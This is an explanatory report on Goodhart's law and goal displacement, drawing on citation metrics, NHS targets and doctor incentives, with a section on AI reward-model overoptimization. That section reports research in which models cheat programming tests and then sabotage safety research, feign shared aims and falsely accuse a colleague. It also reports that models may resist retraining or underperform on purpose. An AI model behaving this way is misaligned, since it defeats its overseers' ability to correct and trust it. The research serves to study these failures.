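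Ridgway added that people tend to think a measure defines what is important in their job, even if managers introduced it only for information. This goes further than Goodhart's law because it suggests how a measure could change what people think their job is for, even when no reward is attached to it.

### Merton's warning about citations

Merton himself applied goal displacement to measurement in the 1970s. Eugene Garfield's company, the Institute for Scientific Information, sold an index of which scientific papers cited which others, and Garfield had begun to recommend it for identifying promising researchers. In June 1974 Merton convened a conference at Stanford on how to measure science. He told participants he wanted to put "the problem of goal displacement" on the record, and predicted that scientists would change how they cited as more people used citations to judge them. In August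 he warned Garfield in a letter that when an organization uses an indicator to hand out rewards, people tend to manipulate it "so that it no longer indicates what it once did".

This is essentially Goodhart's law, stated a year before the conference in Sydney. Merton was also using his own term loosely, because scientists who agree to cite one another want promotion or prestige, which they presumably wanted before anybody counted citations. He had kept closer to his original meaning in a 1969 article, where he complained that scientists were starting to value "publication for its own sake". A scientist who is proud of having written 200 papers but cares little what is in them is treating a measure as a goal in itself.

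Garfield replied that if displacement occurred over the next ten or twenty years, people would have to stop using the index as an indicator of quality. Merton reassured him that science as a whole would change only after massive use of citation counts in appointments, promotions and grants, which was "not in the cards". Merton was wrong, and by 1981 Garfield's company was planning a product for evaluating researchers by their citations. Merton told Garfield that he would share responsibility for its misuse.

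Clarivate, which now owns the index, also publishes the impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *When the Scoreboard Becomes the Game, It's Time to Recalibrate Research Metrics* (2025), Clarivate suppressed the impact factors of 17 journals in 2024 for excessive self-citation and for "citation stacking", in which journals cite each other to raise their scores. It had suppressed four the year before. The rise could reflect stricter policing as well as more cheating, and although the suppressions are evidence of gaming, they don't show what the editors valued.

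The two ideas remain hard to separate in this literature. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) list goal displacement among the effects of citation indicators, and describe it as a high score becoming "a target in itself", which people may pursue by gaming the system. That description fits both an editor who wants to keep his job and one who sincerely believes a good journal is one with a high impact factor.

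### Star ratings and the eight-minute spike

In 2001 Tony Blair's government began giving star ratings to trusts, the organizations that run hospitals and ambulances in England's National Health Service (NHS). Each trust received zero to three stars based on about 50 kinds of target, a small number of which counted most. The government published the results, and managers of poorly rated trusts risked losing their jobs.

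Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. Ambulance trusts had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000, evidently because missing the target had few consequences. After the government made it a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

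Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. Bevan and Hood show a graph of such corrected times with a spike at eight minutes. If crews record their times honestly, the graph should slope down fairly smoothly around that point, because ambulances are about as likely to arrive just after the limit as just before it. The spike strongly suggests that staff had recorded journeys of between eight and nine minutes as shorter than they were. Trusts also differed in which calls they classed as life-threatening, with the share ranging from under 10% to over 50%.

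Critics alleged that some trusts had moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where an ambulance can reach more people in eight minutes. Unlike altering a record, this would have got help to townspeople sooner, but people in villages would have waited longer. The rules also hid some waits. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* points out that the clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment had to wait for a second vehicle.

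Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Some met the target of finding a bed within twelve hours for each patient they admitted by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. One eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

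Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was because nobody had audited the data systematically. In the studies they found, between 7% and 33% of trusts had done it. Patient surveys suggested that the official figures were too high. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients remembered being there for less than four hours. Some of this gap may come from patients misjudging how long they waited rather than from dishonesty.

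The same article sorts health workers and their organizations by motive. One group, the "reactive gamers", broadly shares the government's goals but games the system when it has a reason and an opportunity. Bevan and Hood worried that honest staff would join this group after learning that honesty put them at a disadvantage. They recommended independent audits of the data, more visits by inspectors, and keeping some details of the assessment secret until it was over, just as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are working.

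### Shorter waits in England than in Scotland

If gaming explained all of the improvement, patients would have gained nothing from the targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, tested this possibility for planned treatment such as routine operations. They compared England with Scotland, which had a very similar health service and, until it gained its own government in 1999, much the same policy. Scotland kept a formal maximum waiting time, but its managers did not face the same sanctions for missing it.

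Using a method called difference-in-differences, the researchers took the change in England from before the policy to after it and subtracted the change in Scotland over the same years. This cancels out anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique. They used quarterly figures for 1997–99 and 2000–04 and left out the year in between, when the Scottish government took over.

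Scotland's published waiting lists left out several groups, including patients who had postponed their treatment and those whom doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 the lists omitted 28% of the roughly 109,000 people waiting. Propper and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with these patients included. They also ran it on hospital discharge records, which neither government used to check waiting-time targets, so managers had less reason to falsify them.

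The table gives the change in England relative to Scotland, in percentage points.

| Share of patients waiting | Published lists | Lists including Scotland's missing patients | Hospital discharge records |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 months | −6.1 | −9.3 | −6.6 |
| More than 9 months | −4.1 | −7.4 | −4.6 |
| More than 12 months | −2.6 | −5.1 | −3.1 |

All nine estimates are statistically significant. The policy cut the share of patients waiting over six months by about 20%, and the share waiting over a year by about 60%, in both the published lists and the discharge records. The similar results from the discharge records are the best reason to think that waits really fell.

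Part of the gap arose because waits in Scotland grew longer in 2001 and 2002. But waits in England also fell. In the discharge records, the share of patients waiting over six months was almost nine percentage points lower in 2003–04 than in 1997–98. Extra staff may explain some of that. When the researchers allowed for staff numbers, the six-month estimate from the published lists shrank from 6.1 points to 3.7. They could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions, because England introduced both together. Nor could they tell whether hospitals had neglected other patients, as the eye department did.

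### The four-hour target and deaths

When their target came fully into force in 2004, emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The threshold fell to 95% in November 2010. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, report that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned on average for treating one. Many departments installed software that changed the colour of the screen when a patient had waited a set time, such as three hours.

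Gruber and colleagues studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. A graph of the time patients spent in the department has a large spike just before four hours. There were no comparable records from before the target, so the researchers estimated what the graph would have looked like without it. They assumed that the target had not affected visits of less than three hours or more than six hours and forty minutes, fitted a smooth curve to those visits, and used the curve to estimate the rest. Compared with this estimate, affected patients left 21 minutes earlier on average.

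Deaths were harder to study because the target moved some patients from the group who stayed longer than four hours into the group who left sooner. This alone could change the death rate in each group, even if care had not changed. The researchers calculated how large that effect would be if doctors hurried patients along more or less at random, and attributed any remaining difference to changes in care. To check that assumption, they compared patients' characteristics and found that those hurried along were about the same age as the others and no more likely to have come by ambulance, but had slightly worse medical histories. If that mattered, it would probably have made the target look less beneficial than it was.

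Under pressure to meet the target, doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to meet the target, because these patients received little treatment on the ward. Yet among patients affected by the target, 30-day mortality fell by 14% and one-year mortality by 3%. The journal version (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye 2023) reports the same reductions in waiting time and 30-day mortality.

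The researchers attribute the fall in deaths to shorter waits, because deaths fell most among the kinds of patients whose waits had shortened most, and not among those whose chance of admission had risen most. In their summary on VoxEU, where economists describe their research, they acknowledge that this comparison is not causal. Evidence from Australia, which introduced a similar rule, is less clear. Open Forum reports that a study of 16 hospitals there found less crowding but did not establish whether fewer patients died within 30 days.

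If the English result is right, the four-hour target saved lives even though it distorted medical decisions. Hospitals could raise the share of patients who left within four hours by admitting people who did not need a bed, which made that share a poorer guide to the quality of care. Goodhart's law is about how well the measure works, so it is compatible with an improvement in the care itself.

### Where the targets stand in 2026

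The targets are still in place, although the star ratings have gone. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) found that the English NHS was failing to meet nine of its eleven waiting-time standards. Emergency departments last met theirs in 2015, according to National Health Executive's *New research lays waiting time target failures bare*.

Black (2022) reported in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* that NHS England was planning to abolish the four-hour target, though the target was later kept. He argued against abolishing it because patients who wait much longer than four hours for a ward bed are more likely to die.

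At the start of 2026, the government's main measure of success for the NHS was another standard, that 92% of patients should start planned treatment within 18 weeks of referral. Institute for Government researchers think the government will miss this target unless hospitals become much better run. The IFS, a public spending research institute, notes that the causes of changes in waiting times are poorly understood, which makes it hard to judge the government's chances. The King's Fund, a health charity, has warned that focusing too much on one hospital target could undermine efforts to prevent illness and to treat more people outside hospital. This is the eye department's problem on a national scale, because a target for hospital treatment gives managers little reason to invest in keeping people out of hospital.

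### Does anyone have to value the number?

English hospitals could have done all of this without anyone changing their mind about what a hospital is for. A cynical manager will find a patient a bed after three hours and fifty minutes to keep his job, and a conscientious doctor may do the same because she knows that a fine would reduce the money for nurses. Goodhart's law applies to both, since both contribute to the spike.

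For goal displacement to occur, the manager would also have to come to think that a good four-hour figure was what made a hospital good, and remain proud of the figure after finding patients on trolleys in the hallway. Goal displacement can happen without a statistic to corrupt, as when an official clings to a rule even though nobody measures or rewards compliance with it.

One may lead to the other. A nurse who starts work in a department where the screen changes colour at three hours might learn that meeting the target is the job, much as Ridgway suggested. Her older colleagues, who remember working without the target, might still see it as a nuisance, but the hospital's figures would be the same whichever of them was on duty.

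### Taking the reward away

One way to tell them apart is to remove the reward and see whether people carry on, a withdrawal test that is this report's own proposal. People should stop if they wanted only the money or the stars, and continue if they have come to value the measure. The test works best on behaviour that has little use apart from the measure, because people who go on doing useful work without a bonus may care about the work itself.

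From 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework paid British family doctors' practices for tasks such as measuring the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. In a 2014 *BMJ* article, Evangelos Kontopantelis and colleagues used the records of 644 practices to study performance after the scheme stopped paying for eight such tasks, two in 2006 and six in 2011. Performance stayed roughly the same. Flu vaccination of people with asthma fell slightly, and performance did not change significantly on five of the six tasks for which payment ended in 2011.

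The result is only weak evidence that the doctors had come to value the tasks for themselves. As the researchers acknowledged, other payments still rewarded all eight tasks indirectly or in part. For example, the scheme still paid doctors for keeping patients' blood pressure under control, which they could hardly do without measuring it.

The scheme ended more payments in 2014. In a 2018 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Mark Minchin and colleagues studied twelve of the affected tasks, using records from 2,819 English practices for 2010 to 2017. Recorded performance fell on all twelve in the first year but hardly changed on six tasks that the scheme still paid for. Recorded lifestyle advice to people with high blood pressure fell the most, by 62 percentage points, while thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points.

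Some doctors may have kept giving advice but stopped recording it. That is a less likely explanation for thyroid tests, because laboratory results enter the patient's record automatically, so some patients probably did miss a test. Either way, doctors had done much of the recording for the money. This is evidence against goal displacement among them, at least for lifestyle advice, because doctors who valued a complete record for its own sake would have kept recording it.

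Most patients with an underactive thyroid still got their test. This isn't good evidence of goal displacement either, since the test helps doctors set the right dose of medicine, and a doctor who had never cared about the scheme would have ordered it anyway.

People may also persist with something useless out of habit. A nurse who has run the same annual check-up for ten years may go on filling in a box because it is still on her screen, without caring whether anyone reads it. Practices had also organized their staff and software around the scheme, and those arrangements remained after the payments ended. To distinguish habit from goal displacement, researchers could watch what people do when something interrupts the routine. If new software leaves out the box, a nurse acting from habit will probably forget about it, while one who had come to value the record will look for somewhere else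 to enter it.

The same difficulty would have arisen if NHS England had abolished the four-hour target. If the spike had disappeared, that would probably have meant staff had been responding to pressure from their managers. If it had remained, researchers would first have had to check whether the screens still changed colour at three hours.

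## Proxy optimization: an AI model trained against a learned score

Hospital managers responded to waiting-time targets because their jobs depended on it. A language model, an AI system that produces text, has no job, but training it for a high score can make the score misleading in much the same way. Such training is a form of proxy optimization, which means selecting or training for a high value of a proxy regardless of the effect on the aim behind it. Researchers can repeat the training many times and measure the aim separately, so they can chart what happens as they optimize the proxy more strongly.

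### How a reward model works

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. This makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful, so developers train it further to give answers that people prefer. The model produces too many answers during this training for people to read them all. Developers therefore build a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer.

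*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the usual way to train a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns from these choices to score answers, usually giving the preferred answer the higher score. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Equal scores mean 50%, and a one-point lead for the first answer means about 73%.

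Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model. They measure this distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ.

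A reward model can easily learn to reward something other than what people valued in the answers they chose. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, perhaps because people had liked some polite answers for other reasons. Training against such a reward model encourages apologies even when there is nothing to apologize for.

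### The best of a hundred answers

In the simplest case, an answer's score is M = U + E, where U is its true quality and E is an error. Suppose U and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. M then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.

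Gao and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. When both means are zero, the expected quality of an answer is its score multiplied by Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(E)). Here the two variances are equal, so half the winner's score is luck and its true quality is about 1.8.

| Number of answers | Winner's score (M) | Winner's true quality (U) | Quality of the truly best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
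| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The score overstates quality by more in each row, but quality also keeps rising. M is therefore a badly misleading measure of how good the answers are, though using it to choose between answers still works much better than choosing at random.

The size of a reward model's error matters less than how the error varies between answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the answers perfectly, so using it to select answers does no harm.

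### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is also heavy-tailed. If we ranked everyone in a country by their height in centimetres plus their wealth in thousands of pounds, the people at the top would be billionaires of fairly ordinary height. Selecting more strictly would find richer people, but they would be hardly any taller.

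Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selecting answers by a reward model's score can also fail to improve their quality. If the score's errors are independent of quality and sufficiently light-tailed, the expected quality of the selected answers rises without limit as selection gets stricter, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, expected quality eventually falls back to that of an answer chosen at random, even though the scores are extremely high.

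Penalizing a model's distance from the original, measured by KL divergence, does not necessarily prevent this. A language model could keep almost all its old answers and very occasionally give one that mistakenly receives an enormous score. Its average score would rise sharply, while the KL divergence and the quality of its answers would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues showed that such a model can exist, but training would not necessarily produce it.

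Kwa and colleagues also checked the scores of two publicly available reward models. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but a test on random strings was harder to interpret. The results suggest that these reward models had light-tailed errors, though they don't rule out problems with other sources of reward. They also thought that real errors probably depend on quality, which their more reassuring theorems do not allow for.

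*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the aim. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach to cases where the gap is not independent of the aim.

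The harm from a reward model's errors also depends on which answers it misgrades. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a theoretical analysis, found that a reward model can misgrade most answers and still work nearly as well as a perfect one if it ranks roughly the top tenth correctly. Strict selection discards the other answers, so errors among them do little harm.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Chance errors are only one way for a measure to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

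- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also chooses lucky errors, as with the best of 100 answers.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches unusual cases in which the measure and the aim no longer go together.
- **Causal:** someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the aim, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.
- **Adversarial:** people with goals of their own exploit the measure, as in the story that Indians bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

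Several of these variants can occur at once. Suppose people prefer longer answers because they usually contain more information, and the reward model learns to favour length. Padding an answer then raises its score without adding information, which is the causal variant. If the answers grow longer than any that people compared, the reward model is scoring answers outside the range it was trained on, which is the extremal variant. The English ambulance staff who "corrected" their response times are an example of the adversarial variant.

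### How the true score rises and falls

Researchers need to measure the aim itself to see how far training can go before it does harm, but asking people is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

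The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score generally kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers modeled the gold score as R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. For reinforcement learning, replacing βd with β log d gave a better fit. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

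The fall matters because the simple case of independent normal errors cannot produce one. Gao and colleagues thought extremal failures were mainly responsible, since optimization moved the answers away from those the reward model had learned to judge. Reward models withstood optimization better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they were barely better than chance. The penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given KL distance, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

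They also considered replacing the reward model during training with one trained on new comparisons. By their formula, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred.

A gold model's judgements can differ from a person's, and people's choices don't always match what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Their experiment could not detect this kind of failure because they defined the gold model's judgement as correct.

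*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. Performance, as judged by another language model, GPT-4, followed much the same curve as in the earlier work. The pattern therefore cannot come only from exploiting a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional comparisons help, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. For their smallest reward model, an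 ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Their theory also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

Training against a proxy score can make a model much worse at its task. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning this way. The proxy score rose during training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were on average 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so they probably looked more convincing to anyone who did not check them.

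*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which true quality could rise and then fall, but could also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A developer cannot tell from the proxy alone which of these is happening. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system with human judgements that were not used to train it.

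### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Reward hacking is getting a high score on a faulty measure without achieving the aim. Kwa and colleagues mention a program whose designers wanted it to race in a video game but rewarded it for its score. The program learned to get a high score without finishing the course.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the measure is perfectly good. The system learns to pursue something that coincided with the aim during training. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the aim exactly. But in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers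 moved it, the program often missed the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found a fairly simple fix. If the coin appeared at random places in the last fifth of each level during training, the program learned to collect it anywhere. With the coin's position varied, the program could earn more by going to the coin than by running to the end.

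Some writers use the two terms loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms for reward hacking and concepts closely related to it. Distinguishing the two is useful because they need different remedies. A better measure would have helped in the racing game, but the CoinRun agent needed more varied training.

Reward hacking corresponds to Goodhart's law, because in both, optimization makes a proxy less informative about the aim. Goal misgeneralization is closer to goal displacement. Running right was originally a means of reaching the coin, but the program kept doing it when this no longer served that purpose, much like an official who clings to a rule.

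However, there is no evidence that the CoinRun program ever pursued the coin itself, so there may have been no earlier aim to displace. In that respect, it is like the nurse who has never worked without the four-hour target. The program may also never have learned to tell the coin from the wall beside it. In that case, its failure is more like trained incapacity, in which old training misleads someone under new conditions.

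Means can also replace ends in the measure itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out that a reward often mixes what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a person who wants accurate answers might reward citations because they usually help. Marklund and colleagues use a simple mathematical example to show that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to very poor results. This is reward hacking, because the system optimizes the reward it was given, but the measure was faulty because people had confused a means with an end.

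### When cheating spreads to other conduct

Experiments on language models suggest that gaming a score can also affect behavior unrelated to the score. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose tests a model could cheat.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat in this study also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was to tell the models during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. They still cheated, but they did not develop the other misconduct.

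Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a publicly available model. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems to make them wrong, so an honest solution might not pass. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly all the time by the end of training.

The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model worked as an assistant at a trading firm and could expand its role by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the law. Average misconduct across the situations rose as cheating became common, but not in training runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models told that cheating was acceptable behaved much like those that had never cheated.

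Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this remedy in the models they tested. The evidence that cheating can spread is therefore better than the evidence for how to stop it. All these experiments also made cheating unusually easy, so they provide little evidence of how often it spreads in ordinary training.

Jose and Stastny also tried changing the model's beliefs before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. But after it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher means more misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view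 of a practice is therefore a poor guide to how training in that practice will affect it.

These results are not clear cases of either Goodhart's law or goal displacement. Goodhart's law is about measures, but the misconduct appeared where the model had no test to pass. In goal displacement, a means becomes an end, but falsely accusing a colleague was never a means of passing a programming test. Jose and Stastny suggest that the models had already associated reward hacking with misconduct in general, so learning one made the other more likely.

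### Where the comparison with officials fails

Merton attributed goal displacement to discipline, secure careers, loyalty among colleagues and pride of craft. None of these social causes applied to the CoinRun program, which ran to the right because training had strengthened whatever behaviour led to the coin. Its behaviour resembles an official's attachment to a rule, but it is not evidence that Merton was right about offices, and his theory gives no reason to expect the same failure in a model.

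Merton's idea of overshooting partly carries over. He could not say how much devotion to rules was too much, but Gao and colleagues could locate the point at which more training began to do harm. They could do so only because they had a gold model, which a government office lacks, to define the aim.

Tests for goal displacement in people are also hard to apply to models. Withdrawing the reward reveals little, because a model normally keeps what it has learned when training ends. It will go on apologizing or running to the right regardless of why it learned to. A more useful test is to put the model in a situation where the learned behaviour no longer serves its purpose, as the researchers did by moving the coin.

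AI models sometimes do have colleagues of a kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they seemed driven mainly by interest in how their test was scored. Some had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This resembles how officials defend shared interests, though the agents had been exchanging messages for days, whereas officials build up loyalties over a career.

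Models may also resist correction, as Merton's officials did. Jose and Stastny cite research suggesting that more capable models may protect their existing goals during training, or deliberately perform badly to avoid being changed. Even if the behaviour is similar, the remedies for officials may not help with models. An office can tell its staff they won't be blamed for making a sensible exception, but the CoinRun program needed training levels in which the coin was somewhere else.

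## Essays marked by machine in Texas schools, and what sociology predicts

Since December 2023, a computer program has marked most of the written answers in Texas's state school tests. Like a reward model, it learned to predict people's judgements. But pupils and teachers have far more at stake than a language model does, because a mark can affect whether a pupil graduates, whether a teacher gets a pay rise, and whether the state replaces an elected school board.

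Michels, Merton and Winner did not write about machines that mark essays, so predictions about Texas have to be drawn from their theories. Each prediction is useful only if events there could count against it.

### Predictions that could fail

On Merton's account, following a rule protects an official from blame, and following a score can do the same. If so, officials would be more likely to accept a score they doubt when doing so protects them from blame. The prediction is wrong if they overrule doubtful scores equally often whether or not accepting them offers that protection.

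Michels would expect control over schools to pass to the people who run the scoring, because they understand it and hold the records. He would also expect them to defend the scoring when it goes wrong. Evidence that schools kept their influence, or that the people in charge readily exposed the program's faults, would count against his view.

Winner's theory implies that teachers and officials will gradually redefine good writing as the kind of writing the program can score. Their behavior would contradict the theory if they kept an aim that the program could not score and assessed it another way.

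In a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Such procedures often get in the way, so organizations practise decoupling, keeping the procedures for outside approval while doing the real work separately. Meyer and Rowan wrote that "schools produce students, not learning". A school can report exactly how many pupils completed a grade, but few people inspect its lessons. Meyer and Rowan would expect Texas schools to satisfy the score on paper and leave teaching much as it was. That prediction is wrong if teachers change their lessons to suit the score.

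Winner's account and Meyer and Rowan's cannot both be true of the same classroom, because Winner expects the score to change what teachers are trying to do and Meyer and Rowan expect it not to.

### Law schools under a single ranking

Another prediction comes from Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, sociologists who studied how American law schools responded to the annual ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*. In a 2007 article, they described schools moving resources, redefining jobs and gaming the ranking. Their book from the same research, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), draws on their observations and more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students.

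The ranking rewarded high entrance-test scores, so law schools shifted scholarship money from students in financial need to applicants who had done well on the test. It also included a reputation survey, and schools spent money on glossy brochures for the people who might fill it in. Careers staff spent more time finding out whether graduates had jobs, which left less time to help students find them. Some schools put applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes that the ranking did not count at the time.

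Administrators who dislike a ranking may blame it for changes that would have happened anyway, and Espeland and Sauder had no unranked law schools for comparison. Still, people at many schools described the same changes, which closely matched the ranking's formula. This research predicts that Texas districts will move money and attention to whatever counts towards their ratings. The prediction is wrong if districts give as much attention to pupils whose marks cannot affect a rating as to those whose marks can.

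Espeland and Sauder also compared law schools with business schools, which several publications ranked by different methods. A business school that fell in one ranking could point to another, so it depended less on any single formula. This supports a more hopeful prediction about AI. When marking is expensive, an authority may have to settle for questions with easily counted answers, as the College Board did. If a machine can mark essays cheaply, the authority can ask for more writing, change the questions often, and check several measures against one another, which would bring the proxy closer to the aim. The prediction fails if tests stay as narrow as before or everything still depends on one score.

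### How the program marks an essay

The tests are the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. From the 2022–23 school year, state law limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the redesigned tests had six to seven times as many questions requiring a written answer as the old ones. *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), an opinion of the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals, put the total for 2024 at about 15.8 million answers, which the state had to mark and report within 21 days.

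The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimated that marking everything by hand would cost an extra $15–20 million a year. It told The Austin Chronicle that the change had saved about $9.8 million. Reports differ on how many temporary markers were replaced. An agency official told the Tribune that the number would fall from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000, while the Chronicle reported a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000.

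To train the program, the Texas Education Agency collected 3,000 answers that people had already marked. Its contractor, Cambium Assessment, builds separate models for each question. According to the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, an evaluation of that spring's reading and writing tests, the models use features such as spelling, grammar, paragraphing and sentence variety, and others related to meaning. They learn which features went with which human marks.

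Two readers normally mark each essay. Each gives up to three points for its ideas and two for its use of language, and the state adds their marks to give a total out of ten. The program imitates this with two models, each trained to predict one reader's marks.

The program learns from examples, and its only standard of good writing is what human markers rewarded. The agency nevertheless objects to calling it AI, because it does not write text as ChatGPT does or learn from one answer to the next.

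The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that people mark at least a quarter of the answers, and that their mark replaces the program's. Human markers receive a random sample of about 10% of answers, plus unusual answers and those for which the program's estimated chance of matching a human mark is low. They do not see the program's mark. In spring 2024, people decided 28.2% of the 9.7 million marks in the evaluation. Cambium also retrained the models on some of that spring's human marks and rescored all the answers with the new versions.

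Some answers receive zero without a person reading them. They include blank answers, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays in which at least 80% of the text matches the passage or the question. Automatic zeros made up about 10% of essays in spring 2024, and nearly 16% in the third grade, where pupils are eight or nine. A person would probably have given most of these essays zero too.

In the random sample, each model matched the mark of the reader it imitated on 60% to 76% of essays, depending on the question and whether the mark was for ideas or language. Two human readers agreed on 60% to 74%. The program therefore predicts a human mark about as well as another person's mark does. These agreement rates don't measure whether human markers, who have to read quickly and follow a scoring guide, recognize good writing.

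### A sudden rise in zeros

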